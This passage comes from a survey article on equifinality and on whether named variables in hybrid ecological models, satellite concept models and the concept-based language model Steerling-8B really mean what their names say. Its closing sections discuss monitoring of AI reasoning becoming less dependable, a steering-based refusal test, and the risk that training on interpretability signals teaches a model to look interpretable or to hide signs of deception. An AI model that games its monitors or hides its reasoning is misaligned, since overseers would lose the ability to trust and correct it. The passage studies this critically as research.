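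They also generated artificial respiration data from the Neustift weather and left the hottest fifth out of training. The table shows their harder test, in which base respiration had a sharp bend. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Model | R² for total respiration | R² for base respiration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hybrid, smooth rule to keep base respiration positive | 0.948 | −0.265 |
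| Ordinary hybrid, simple cut-off at zero | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| ScIReN, simple cut-off at zero | 0.961 | 0.993 |

The first model predicted total respiration well, but its estimate of base respiration was less accurate than a constant guess. Changing the rule that keeps base respiration positive mostly fixed this but hardly changed the accuracy for total respiration. Someone who checked only the total would have had little reason to prefer the second model.

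Fan and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation of soil carbon. An ordinary hybrid model predicted the amount of carbon with an R² of 0.996, but its R² for the hidden parameters that control that amount was 0.226. ScIReN's values were 0.999 and 0.989, respectively.

These tests suit a method that prefers simplicity, because Fan and colleagues built the artificial data from a few simple relationships. With real soil measurements, ScIReN and the ordinary hybrid predicted carbon about equally well, and there were no measurements of the hidden parameters to check their estimates against. The relationships ScIReN learned agreed with what ecologists expect, but a wrong model could also produce plausible relationships. An oversimplified model, however, is easy to detect. When Fan and colleagues used a version of ScIReN that could not represent the sharp bend, its R² for total respiration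 fell to 0.651.

### Evaporation through leaves, from soil and from wet canopies

In the respiration formula, two unknown quantities multiply each other. Adding unknown quantities causes the same difficulty. Evapotranspiration, the water that land loses to the air, is

ET = T + E_s + E_i.

Here T is transpiration, the water that plants release through their leaves; E_s is evaporation from the soil; and E_i is interception evaporation, the evaporation of rain caught on leaves and branches. A field that loses 3 mm of water in a day may have lost 2 mm of it through plants, or only 1 mm. The difference matters in a drought because plants lose water through the same pores that take in carbon dioxide.

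Large-scale data sets give total evapotranspiration but don't separate evaporation from transpiration. Researchers can measure transpiration in individual plants with sap-flow sensors, but *Partitioning of Eddy Covariance Footprint Evapotranspiration* (2025), a study of a US desert, notes that data on the split are too scarce at the scales and over the periods researchers need.

*H2CM (v1.0)* (Baghirov, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a global hybrid model of the water and carbon cycles. Neural networks supply quantities such as base respiration and water use efficiency (the carbon plants take up per unit of water transpired). Fixed equations then compute the flows of water and carbon. Training compares some of these flows, including total evapotranspiration, river runoff and photosynthesis, with observation-based estimates.

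The photosynthesis data do not settle how much water plants transpire, because the model computes photosynthesis as

photosynthesis = T × water use efficiency × CO₂ × β,

where β is a constant for the effect of extra carbon dioxide on plants. Doubling transpiration and halving water use efficiency gives the same photosynthesis. So does doubling β and halving water use efficiency.

Baghirov and colleagues trained ten versions of H2CM, each on a different selection of places, and found signs that the data do not determine two of the model's constants. The estimates of β, the increase in photosynthesis per 100 parts per million of extra carbon dioxide, ranged from 27% to 63%, while observational studies suggest about 15%. The estimates of Q10, which here covers only respiration by microbes and other organisms that don't photosynthesise, all lay between 1.24 and 1.27, below the published range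 of 1.4 to 2.

The wide range for β was an obvious warning, but Q10 looked well determined because its range was narrow. Baghirov and colleagues then retrained the model with a preference for a β of 15% and a Q10 of 1.5. It returned exactly these values and performed about as well as before. They had kept temperature out of the network that computes base respiration, but that network still received sunlight and vegetation data, which also follow the seasons. It could probably still account for part of the temperature effect.

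### Pushing equally good models apart

Training a model from several random starts is a common way to estimate uncertainty, but all the runs may settle on similar answers when very different ones would fit as well. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, searched for those other answers deliberately. They trained ten copies of H2CM side by side on the same data and added a loss that pushed each copy's average transpiration away from that of its nearest neighbours:

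L_push = τ × exp(−r/τ).

Here r is the distance to the nearest copy, and τ, which they set to 0.1, controls how far the push reaches. The loss shrinks as the copies move apart.

The push must not make the copies fit the data worse. At each training step, the researchers therefore remove any part of the push that would, to a first approximation, change the fit, and limit the size of the rest. Older methods do something similar, but modern training software then rescales the step for each parameter, so a push that would have left the fit unchanged can make it worse. The new method, NANO, rescales first and then removes the part that would change the fit.

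The table compares NANO with random starts alone and with two older methods, using results averaged over three repeats. The last column shows the spread among the ten copies' estimates of the share of evapotranspiration that comes from plants.

| Method | Median test error | Worst test error | Spread in plants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 1.92 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| Bloop | 2.14 | 2.43 | 0.34 |
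| PCGrad | 1.89 | 2.16 | 0.62 |
| NANO | 1.88 | 2.03 | 0.49 |

With random starts alone, the copies' estimates of the share of evaporated water that came from plants seemed to differ by at most 3 percentage points. NANO found copies whose estimates differed by 49 points, and all of them had smaller errors than the worst copy from random starts.

Gikalo and colleagues call this a lower bound because the push acts only between neighbours. The 62 points from PCGrad also suggest the true range may be wider, although PCGrad's worst copies fitted slightly less well.

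The test error combines eight kinds of data, so a copy could do worse on one and better on another. Gikalo and colleagues checked that total evapotranspiration varied about as much among the NANO copies as among those from random starts. A plant scientist might still reject some of the splits on other grounds, and the researchers tested only one model and one hidden quantity.

The finding does weaken one use of H2CM, the world map of water use efficiency that Baghirov and colleagues present. They note that the map agrees with earlier simulations, and they say that satellite vegetation data and the model's own equations are the main constraints on the split between transpiration and evaporation. If these constraints allow such different amounts of transpiration, the levels on the map are much less certain than the agreement among H2CM's ten original versions suggests, though the geographical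 pattern may still be right.

### When prediction reveals a wrong part

Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, studied the problem in simpler physical systems, where they could also test a remedy. A hidden quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the data, or if all the values that fit are equivalent for practical purposes. In one test, the model combined the equation for an ideal pendulum with a neural network that had to account for friction and an outside force. The model inferred the hidden quantities from observations of a swinging pendulum and used them to reproduce the motion.

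Their remedy is a form of meta-learning in which the model is given several recordings of the same pendulum and trained to use some of them to help explain the others, so it has to find what the recordings have in common. The researchers also prove that the model needs recordings from enough different pendulums, in this case seven. Results in the experiment levelled off at eight, which is consistent with the proof.

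| Model | Error in reproducing a recording | Error in predicting a new recording | Error in the named physical parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hybrid | 0.027 | 1.74 | 0.041 |
| Hybrid with meta-learning | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.016 |

The ordinary hybrid reproduced the recordings slightly better, but its error was 25 times as large when it predicted the same pendulum from a different starting position. Ye and colleagues therefore suggest testing predictions from different starting positions when nobody knows the true hidden values. On a simulated double pendulum, meta-learning barely improved the named physical parameter, so it mainly helps the neural part. It also requires people to know, or guess well, which recordings come from the same system.

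Ye and colleagues argue that the physical part is identifiable in principle, because its formula is fixed and changing its parameters would worsen the fit. That argument may not hold when the network can imitate the formula, as in the respiration model. A model with an incorrect Q10 of 3 would pass their prediction test on any new night between 5 and 25 °C. Testing in hotter weather may not expose such an error either. Fan and colleagues' test data included temperatures above those in training, yet the hybrid with the meaningless base respiration still had an R² of 0.948.

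### Reporting what the data leave open

An overseer can trust a named value more if changing it makes the fit worse. Developers can fix a constant at another plausible value, retrain the model and compare the errors, much as Baghirov and colleagues did with Q10. For hidden quantities that vary over time and space, they can train several copies of the model and push their estimates apart, as Gikalo and colleagues did. Training ten copies this way took about 12 hours, compared with 9 hours for ordinary training.

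A check that takes less computation is to change each parameter slightly and record how every prediction responds. If raising one parameter by 1% has the same effect as raising another by 1%, the data cannot distinguish them. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) uses this idea to choose smaller hybrid models whose parameters the data can distinguish. The check covers only small changes around one trained model, so it can miss a very different model that fits equally well.

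When the data do not determine a value, a model's display should give the range across equally good fits, not the spread across random starts. For H2CM, it could show total evapotranspiration as a single estimate and mark the plants' share as uncertain by at least 49 percentage points. Sometimes the data determine a combination of quantities but not each one separately. For example, they can constrain the product of transpiration and water use efficiency through photosynthesis. *H2MV (v1.0)*, which describes H2CM's predecessor, reports that the model predicted changes in stored water reliably but that the data did not determine average soil moisture. A user could rely on such a model to detect that the ground is drying, but not to estimate how much water is left.

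Developers can also fill the gap with an assumption, if they label it as one. Fan and colleagues' soil model has 21 parameters. In their simulated test, they estimated only the four that affected the results most and left the others at standard values. H2CM's Q10 of 1.5 was also assumed, and a reader who saw only the finished model could mistake the value for a finding.

Additional measurements can narrow the range of solutions that fit the data. Cohrs and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to split net carbon dioxide exchange into photosynthesis and respiration, in which different random starts produced different splits. The splits varied less when the model also had to predict the faint light that plants give off during photosynthesis. Sap-flow measurements could help in the same way with transpiration, at least where researchers have enough sensors.

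## Named concepts and physical variables read from satellite images

Unlike sap-flow sensors, satellites cover the whole planet, but they record only radiation, so researchers have to infer leaf area, land use and any other concept or variable. Few of these have ground measurements, and many studies check only the final prediction.

### Landscape beauty from borrowed labels

In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts how beautiful people will find a landscape. They used about 212,000 ground-level photographs of Great Britain that volunteers had rated from 1 to 10. These photographs had no labels for their contents, so the researchers trained the concept layer on a separate dataset, SUN Attributes, which has labels for 102 attributes such as "climbing" and "swimming".

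The model combines attributes into groups, because a road may mean one thing among mountains and another among warehouses. The score of group i is

zᵢ = a₁^(Gᵢ₁) × a₂^(Gᵢ₂) × …,

where each a is the predicted probability of an attribute and the weights G add up to one. With two equally weighted attributes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give a group score of 0.9, while 0.9 and 0.01 give about 0.09, so the group counts only if both are present. Each group then raises or lowers the beauty score. Only 27 attributes and nine groups ended up having much influence, few enough for a person to read.

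Labels from a separate source remove one cause of leakage. In the bird data, every crow had the same attribute labels, so the labels encoded the species. The people who labelled the SUN photographs were looking at different pictures and had no beauty ratings, so their labels could not encode those ratings.

Training can still let the beauty ratings influence the attribute scores. Marcos and colleagues first trained the network on attributes alone, and in the last step adjusted the whole model to predict beauty as well. The penalty for wrong attributes applied only to the SUN photographs, so the network could raise its "climbing" score for a pretty British hillside without penalty, as long as its scores for the SUN photographs stayed accurate.

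That last step raised the share of photograph pairs that the model ranked correctly by beauty from about 73% to about 80% (Kendall's τ, a measure of ranking, rose from 0.468 to 0.609). An opaque network ranked 82% correctly. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, since the same step also trained the groups and their weights. Training those with the attribute network frozen would show how much of the gain depends on changing the attribute scores.

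Marcos and colleagues found that attribute accuracy hardly fell on the SUN photographs, but this doesn't show what the scores mean on the landscape photographs. For those, they mapped where each group of attributes was active and compared this with a land-cover map. Mountain groups were active over bare rock and urban groups over towns. But a map of averages can look right even if the scores for individual photographs also carry information about beauty.

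The model did match the opaque network on 1.7 million photographs from Flickr. The photographs had no ratings, so the researchers averaged the predictions over map squares and compared these averages with average ratings from the original collection. This comparison tests only prediction, and averaging may hide differences between the models.

The concept layer was most useful for explaining mistakes. The model underrated one photograph because of a boat and other man-made features. It overrated another because of the rugged terrain and because it had no attribute for the graffiti in the picture. The opaque network also got both photographs wrong, but its output didn't show what to fix.

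### Concept questions that name the answer

Researchers can avoid attribute labels by using vision-language models. In *APERTURE*, Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) identify industrial sites by asking Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, yes-or-no questions such as whether a chimney is visible. They compute each concept's score from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". To score a class such as "oil refinery", they average the scores of its concepts, with no further training.

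A chimney can take up less than 0.4% of a satellite image, so Aperture also zooms in. It repeatedly selects the quarter of the image rated most likely to contain the object, then repeats the concept question on the close-up. The whole image counts for 75% of the final concept score and the close-up for 25%.

Mondal and colleagues tested this on 800 sites of six types in India, China and the United States. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the six types. An F1 score drops when a model misses sites or raises false alarms, and its maximum is 100.

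| What Gemma 4 answers | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Which class the site belongs to | 70.4 |
| General concept questions, whole image | 70.8 |
| Concept questions written for each class and country, whole image | 78.6 |
| Class-specific questions, close-ups only | 55.1 |
| Class-specific questions, whole image and close-ups (Aperture) | 80.2 |

Concepts alone brought almost no improvement over asking for the class directly. The gain came when the questions were specific to a class, which may let the class leak into the concepts. According to the paper, its questions leave out the class name, but the whole-image template in its appendix is a question about whether an object "of the kind found at" a named type of facility is visible. A model that recognises a nuclear plant could then answer yes for each of its parts without finding them.

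The fall from 78.6 to 70.8 with general questions is an imprecise measure of this leakage, because those questions also lack useful details about how a part looks in each setting. Asking the same detailed questions without the class name would be a fairer test. The close-up questions for individual objects omit the name, but their low score has other causes too, since a wider search for the right close-up raised it to 64.1.

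Mondal and colleagues digitally erased three parts from each of 90 images to test whether the scores depend on visible evidence. Erasing the first part lowered the average score for the correct class by 0.04 with Aperture and by 0.03 when Gemma 4 judged the class directly. Erasing all three lowered it by 0.43 and 0.36, respectively. Someone reading the concepts would need to know whether erasing a chimney lowers the "chimney" score more than the "cooling tower" score, but these class scores don't show that.

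Adding descriptions of a cleaner type of brick kiln to the concept list raised the average score for recognising 100 converted kilns from 0.34 to 0.73. This is a convenient way for experts to update a model. But all the kilns tested had converted, so the result doesn't show whether the new descriptions would also raise the scores of kilns that hadn't.

The opaque baseline for Aperture was the same model answering directly, rather than a network trained on these sites. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Aperture scored 95.7 and the direct answers scored 90.1.

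### Removing redundant concepts

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts classes from concept scores produced by CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. Most concept bottleneck models that use CLIP scores have a linear label predictor, but the Hoeffding model learns a curve for each concept, so a score can have no effect until it passes a threshold. It trains a large set of decision trees, splits their combined prediction into one curve per concept, and keeps only the concepts with the most influence.

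A straight line often fits such a threshold badly, and a linear model may use irrelevant concepts to compensate. Bénard and colleagues tested this by adding a decoy for every concept, a noisy copy of its score with the highest fifth of values flattened. The decoys added no useful information to the originals. The table shows results with an average of five concepts per class.

| Overhead images | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, Hoeffding | Decoys among chosen concepts, linear | Decoys among chosen concepts, Hoeffding |
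|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (10 types of land) | 83.0% | 86.4% | 50% | 0% |
| RESISC (45 types of scene) | 83.5% | 84.5% | 42% | 3.5% |
| xView (vehicles, aircraft, vessels) | 90.6% | 94.2% | 59% | 0% |

With ten concepts per class, the two were about equally accurate, but the linear model still chose many decoys.

The test shows that the Hoeffding model is good at ignoring second-hand information. It can't show whether scores for the original concepts measure what the concept names describe, and some clearly don't. The model counts "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence for forest, but EuroSAT's images come from the Sentinel-2 satellites, whose smallest pixels are 10 metres wide, too coarse to show a swimmer. Bénard and colleagues suspect that CLIP associates the blue-green colour of forests with water, and acknowledge that concept scores can still leak information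 about the class.

They also trained the model to imitate an opaque object detector on xView. With five concepts per class, it gave the same label as the detector about 90% of the time, compared with 67% for the linear version. They propose using the concept model itself to assign labels, so that its explanations apply to the labels people see. Those explanations would be an unreliable account of the detector's own decisions, since even the two models' labels differ in about a tenth of cases.

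Bénard and colleagues tested interventions on ordinary photographs. In one test, most training pictures of beds also contained cats. Deleting the "cat" concept cut the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero, but the Hoeffding model's only from 87% to 82%. They did not run intervention tests on overhead images or have anyone correct individual concept values for those images.

### Leaf area through a simulator

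For plants, physics can replace the labels. A radiative-transfer model is a simulator that computes how much light of each colour a canopy reflects, given its leaf area, chlorophyll, water content and other properties. Researchers want to go the other way, from the light to the properties. They can train an encoder, E, to estimate the properties from a measured spectrum x, and pass the estimates through the simulator, F, to get a reconstructed spectrum:

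x̂ = F(E(x)).

Training adjusts the encoder E until x̂ matches x, while the simulator F stays fixed. In an ordinary autoencoder, the decoder could learn to decode any representation the encoder produced. Here, if the encoder put chlorophyll in the slot for leaf area, the simulator would treat it as leaf area and compute the wrong spectrum. The simulator's equations therefore tie each number to the variable it is named after, without any field measurements.

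*Physics informed Transformer-VAE for biophysical parameter estimation* (Mensah, Aderinto and colleagues, 2025) did this with PROSAIL, a widely used simulator. The model was trained on 500,000 simulated Sentinel-2 spectra and no real ones. Its encoder gives a range of likely values for each property. The training loss combines the error in the spectrum with a penalty for moving too far from the physically plausible ranges.

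They then compared two of the named quantities with measurements from farmland in Spain and Belgium and a forest in England. One was leaf area index, half the total leaf surface above each square metre of ground. The other was canopy chlorophyll, the leaf area index multiplied by the chlorophyll per unit of leaf area. They report accuracy similar to that of models trained on real satellite images. Comparison with field measurements gives much better evidence about a named layer than a good reconstruction does. Testing leaf area separately also matters, because half the leaf area with twice the chlorophyll per unit area would give the same canopy total.

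The other properties are less certain. Each spectrum has ten bands and the encoder estimates eleven properties, so several combinations of properties can fit the same spectrum, another case of equifinality. The simulated training data favour some of these combinations. To avoid unrealistic plants, Mensah and colleagues gave the densest canopies high chlorophyll. Dense canopies usually do have high chlorophyll, but the encoder may learn to infer one from the other and miss a dense crop that is turning yellow, which a farmer would particularly want to find.

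### When the simulator is wrong

The encoder's numbers measure the physical variables they are named after only if the simulator is accurate. Suppose each extra unit of leaf area raises near-infrared reflectance by 0.05, and the simulator's output is always 0.05 too low for a certain forest. If the true leaf area is 3, the encoder can reconstruct the measured reflectance perfectly only by reporting 4, which is a third too high.

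*From Spectra to Biophysical Insights* (She, Atzberger and colleagues, 2024) studied such errors using nearly 18,000 Sentinel-2 spectra from 1,283 forest sites in Austria. The simulator it used, INFORM, tended to underestimate the near-infrared and short-wave light from deciduous forests and overestimate it from conifers. When a standard network trained on INFORM's simulated spectra was applied to the real ones, its estimates of most forest properties shifted towards extreme values.

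Their remedy is a trainable correction, C, after the simulator:

x̂ = C(F(E(x))).

With the correction, the average squared error in the reconstructed spectra was 0.022, compared with 0.668 for the standard network's estimates run through INFORM. These figures alone don't show how much the correction contributed, because the new encoder was also trained on real spectra.

They also don't show that the leaf areas are right. In the example above, the correction could add the missing 0.05 while the encoder outputs the true value of 3, but it could equally add nothing while the encoder outputs 4, or add 0.10 while the encoder outputs 2. Other bands and other forests narrow the possibilities, but a flexible correction weakens the constraint that gave the numbers their meaning.

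Field measurements were largely impractical, so She and colleagues checked whether the estimates looked plausible. Estimated undergrowth declined from April as the canopy filled in and blocked the light, and the estimates for conifers changed less over the year than those for deciduous trees. The estimates also separated tree species better than those of the standard network. This last result is ambiguous, because estimates that also carried information from other parts of the spectrum would separate species well too. Comparing the estimates with measured leaf area at a few dozen sites would be more convincing than all of these checks.

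### Targets computed from the inputs

Like SWAT's simulated streamflow, satellite "observations" can come from a formula that uses the same quantities as the model being tested. For example, NASA estimates plant productivity from MODIS satellite data by multiplying the sunlight that leaves absorb by an efficiency looked up from a land-cover map. A model that predicts these estimates from greenness and land cover is partly learning NASA's formula.

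A simplified case shows how much this can inflate accuracy. Suppose the logarithm of true productivity is the sum of greenness, sunlight and soil water, which vary independently and by equal amounts, and a satellite product adds up only greenness and sunlight.

| Inputs to the model | R² against the product | R² against true productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Greenness and sunlight | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sunlight only | 0.50 | 0.33 |

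The first model looks perfect because its inputs include both variables that make up its target. Anyone analyzing which inputs matter would also conclude that soil water has no effect, which is true for the product even though soil water does affect the plants.

The same problem arises with real data in a Dutch government index of how liveable neighbourhoods are. Levering, Marcos and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the liveability of Dutch cities with aerial images*, trained a network to predict the index through five named scores: population, physical environment, safety, amenities and buildings. The index's makers fitted one formula to residents' opinions and another to house prices, using about 100 variables such as building age, crime and green space, and averaged the two. They then grouped the variables' contributions into the five scores.

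The five scores are a breakdown of the index, so the concept set is complete by construction. Unsurprisingly, the concept model did about as well as an opaque network, with R² differing by only 0.004 in towns absent from both models' training data. This shows that a network can reproduce the index through the index's components, but not that the five scores capture what residents care about.

Images near the edge of a validation area also overlapped with training images, because each image covered 500 by 500 metres around a 100-metre square. The index itself sums some variables over a 200-metre radius. Four towns kept entirely out of training had no such overlap.

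| Score | R² in the training towns (validation areas) | R² in the four new towns |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Physical environment | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Population | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Safety | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Amenities | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Overall liveability | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The loss of overlap may account for only part of the drop, because new places are also harder to predict. Still, the amenities score went from the best predicted in the training towns to the worst in the new ones. It depends on shops, hospitals and other services up to 20 kilometres away, which an aerial image of a few streets can't show. The network can predict that services are near in a large city, but in the village of Beesel its R² for amenities was 0.03. The score for buildings, which are visible from above, held up best.

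Levering and colleagues thus tested the accuracy of every named score, which most of the concept-layer studies above could not do. They did not test whether correcting a score improves the prediction. Their results suggest that a planner could put some trust in the "buildings" score for a new town, but should get "amenities" from a map of services.

*Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026), a later study of the same index, does give its model the locations of shops and other facilities, partly to predict amenities. This is sensible for filling gaps in the index. But in the version of the index that Levering and colleagues used, the amenities score came from the distances to such facilities, so high accuracy on it would mostly show that the model can reconstruct a distance calculation.

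Even a well-tested name can change meaning later. *Time Series Analysis of Urban Liveability* (2023) applied a model trained on 2016 images to images from 2012 and 2020, but checked only the overall score because the definitions of the component scores had changed between versions of the index. For example, social cohesion replaced population after critics objected to the population score's use of ethnicity data. The model would still produce a "population" score for 2020 under the old definition, with no current figure to compare it with.

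## Language models built to predict through named concepts

The Dutch liveability model had five named scores, few enough for a planner to check one by one. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts. According to *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs' February 2026 release announcement, the model is the first whose every output people can trace to concepts they understand. If an output is wrong, they should be able to find the concepts responsible and change their values.

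People who oversee the most advanced models now mainly read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning is readable even though no expert defined it. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming less dependable, partly because models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

### A concept list that software wrote

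Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that they built a concept list, Atlas, because no existing list was broad enough for general text. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and used a language model to tag each chunk with its topics, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags. They then used software to group similar tags, had the language model name each group, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all of the final concepts are topics, about 8% of them medical. A second model then labelled the 11 billion chunks of training text.

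Experts therefore did not define these concepts the way radiologists defined "bone spur". A language model can also write a plausible name for a meaningless group of tags, and Madsen and colleagues tested for this. They showed people only the words most typical of a concept's text, and 55% of the responses rated the words as a recognisable concept and 17% as incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, people then scored possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each name. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72 or less.

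The names seem to describe the text that Atlas grouped under them, at least in this small sample. Labels on individual chunks fit less closely. A language model rated the fit of the second model's labels to new chunks at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant "moderately present". Neither test involved Steerling, so neither shows what the concept values inside it represent.

### How the model divides a token's score

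Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in the text, Steerling's network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model compares h with a stored list of numbers W_y for every possible token y, and a better match gives that token a higher score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 supervised concepts, which have names and labels. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The second part, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 discovered concepts, which had no labels in training. The residual, ε, is the rest of h. The final model uses only the 32 strongest supervised concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position.

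A token's score is then

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. Each concept contributes its activation times the match between its vector and the token. With invented numbers, the score for "ambulance" might divide like this:

| Source | Activation | Match with "ambulance" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medical emergencies" | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
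| "Road traffic" | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Discovered concepts, together | | | 1.1 |
| Residual | | | 0.4 |
| Total score | | | 4.0 |

### What an exact division proves

The contributions always add up to the score exactly, with no estimation, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. An exact total therefore doesn't show that the explanation is correct. If every concept vector were replaced with random numbers, the residual would absorb the difference and the total would still be 4.0. Swapping the names "medical emergencies" and "road traffic" would make the explanation wrong without changing any number in the table.

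The division is also not unique, because with 33,732 vectors to combine and only 4,096 numbers to match, very different sets of activations can produce the same k̂. This is the same equifinality as in the respiration model, where two wrong values multiplied to the right answer. Training produces one set of activations, but matching k̂ doesn't prove that it is the right one.

The table also covers only the last step of the computation, from the activations to the score. It doesn't show how the network's 32 layers computed the activations from the text.

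Madsen and colleagues accept that a concept's computed contribution can be exact even when its name is wrong. In their example, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, which is leakage, as in the image classifiers. The contribution still correctly predicts the effect of editing the concept, but the name describes only part of what the edit changes.

Exactness makes one kind of edit predictable. If someone sets "medical emergencies" to zero and keeps everything else fixed, including the residual, the score for "ambulance" falls by 2.0, whatever the concept really represents. Recomputing the residual would cancel the edit.

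### How training ties the concepts to their labels

The concepts have to get their meaning from training, because the arithmetic can't provide it. Madsen and colleagues combine four losses. The first is the error in predicting hidden tokens, which any language model of this type needs.

The second compares the supervised concepts with their labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

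P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at successive hidden tokens. Activations of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, give a probability of 0.6.

The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of h that the labelled concepts do not account for. The fourth penalises correlation between k̂ and û to keep the discovered concepts from duplicating the labelled ones. Training also randomly switches off part of the residual to discourage the model from relying on the residual.

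This is all joint training, which made leakage possible in Koh and colleagues' bird model. To reduce this risk, Madsen and colleagues use a technique from independent training. They replace the predicted concept values with the labels before the model predicts the text, every time at first and later about half the time.

This measure was tested on smaller models. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens favoured by each concept's vector matched the concept's name. The score reached about 3.7 when the use of labels levelled off at half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when label use declined to zero, although the two models predicted text equally well.

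In the last stage of training, Madsen and colleagues phased out the labels completely, since nobody can supply them when the model is in use. The full-size model's score was 3.73 before this stage and 3.77 after. This is reassuring about the vectors, but the score does not involve the activations. A "sports" vector could favour sensible sports words while its activation also depended on gender.

### How much of the prediction passes through concepts

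Guide Labs reported in February that the concepts accounted for over 84% of the contributions to token scores. Madsen and colleagues later reported 87.6%, and 89.3% for a version trained to follow instructions. They calculate the share as

share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The formula uses absolute values, which can understate the residual's importance. If the supervised concepts contribute +10, the discovered ones −9 and the residual +1, the score is 2. Half of that comes from the residual, but the formula gives the concepts' share as 95%.

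The share also combines supervised and discovered concepts. A model that made nearly all its predictions through discovered concepts could reach 88% while its named concepts contributed almost nothing. People can try to name a discovered concept after training by looking at the tokens it makes more likely, but during training it is much like the side channels in image classifiers. Guide Labs argues that when the share is high, editing concepts changes what the model does instead of slightly adjusting a side channel. For edits to named concepts, only the share from supervised concepts is relevant.

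Guide Labs also tested removing the residual from the finished model and found little effect on several benchmarks. Training a model without a residual from the start had a larger effect. When Madsen and colleagues tried this with a smaller model, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. They decided to keep the residual.

That result is hard to reconcile with *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which describes an earlier design with no residual path to the output. At each of three model sizes, the accuracy curves for models trained with and without concepts almost overlapped. The later design stays accurate partly by letting information bypass the concepts, so its results are weaker evidence that a model can be made interpretable with little loss of accuracy.

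Steerling's finished base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two older models of similar size, averaged 48.2% and 49.3%, and four others scored between 60% and 67%. Steerling used less computation than any of these six models. The results show that the design can produce a working language model, but the models also differ in their data, so the scores don't show how much the concepts lower performance.

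### Steering the text

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the software adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in a series of layers. Later layers then process the addition, so the exact division of the final score no longer predicts the effect of steering. Madsen and colleagues had to measure that effect, using 72 randomly chosen concepts and a language model as judge.

| Method | Concept present (0 to 2) | Text quality (0 to 2) |
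|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering with concept vectors brought out the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of added concept vectors in the model's training. They therefore added short training phases that inserted these vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words typical of it. This helped, but prompting still gave a better combination of concept strength and text quality.

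Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a safety test with prompts that ask for harmful content. Guide Labs suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and copied in the activations that go with the sentence "I cannot help with that." The share of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. This was a larger effect than fine-tuning a different model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrective examples.

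The result shows that changing activations can control the output. It is weaker evidence about the names, because copying the whole pattern of a refusal works whether or not anyone understands the concepts in it. The comparison also covers only harmful prompts. Copying a refusal into every prompt would block useful answers too, so a user would need to know how often the method blocks harmless requests.

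### Training a model to look interpretable

Soon after the release, a critic in an online forum objected that Guide Labs had apparently trained the model on the very signals people would use to check it. Some people in AI safety call this "the most forbidden technique". Training a model to score well on a detector may raise the score without improving what the detector is supposed to measure. The critic worried that Steerling might look interpretable while the concepts it displays had no causal effect on its decisions.

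The evidence addresses part of this. The concepts have a causal effect, because their vectors are part of the sum that produces each score, and steering with them changes the text. The training signal is also milder than the kind that usually causes concern, because the labels describe topics in a text. Training does not penalise the model for, say, showing signs of deception. Such a penalty could teach it to hide them.

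The objection is stronger when it comes to meaning. Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability, and training directly improves the first two and encourages the third:

- The concept loss, which compares activations with labels, ended at 0.002. That looks excellent, but a chunk has only about eight labels among 33,732 concepts. Giving every concept the same tiny probability would also score roughly 0.002.
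- The independence loss measures correlation between the supervised and discovered concepts. It rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions, which means more overlap. Even a value of zero would not rule out hidden information about gender in "sports".
- The concepts' share of the score rises when training shrinks the residual.
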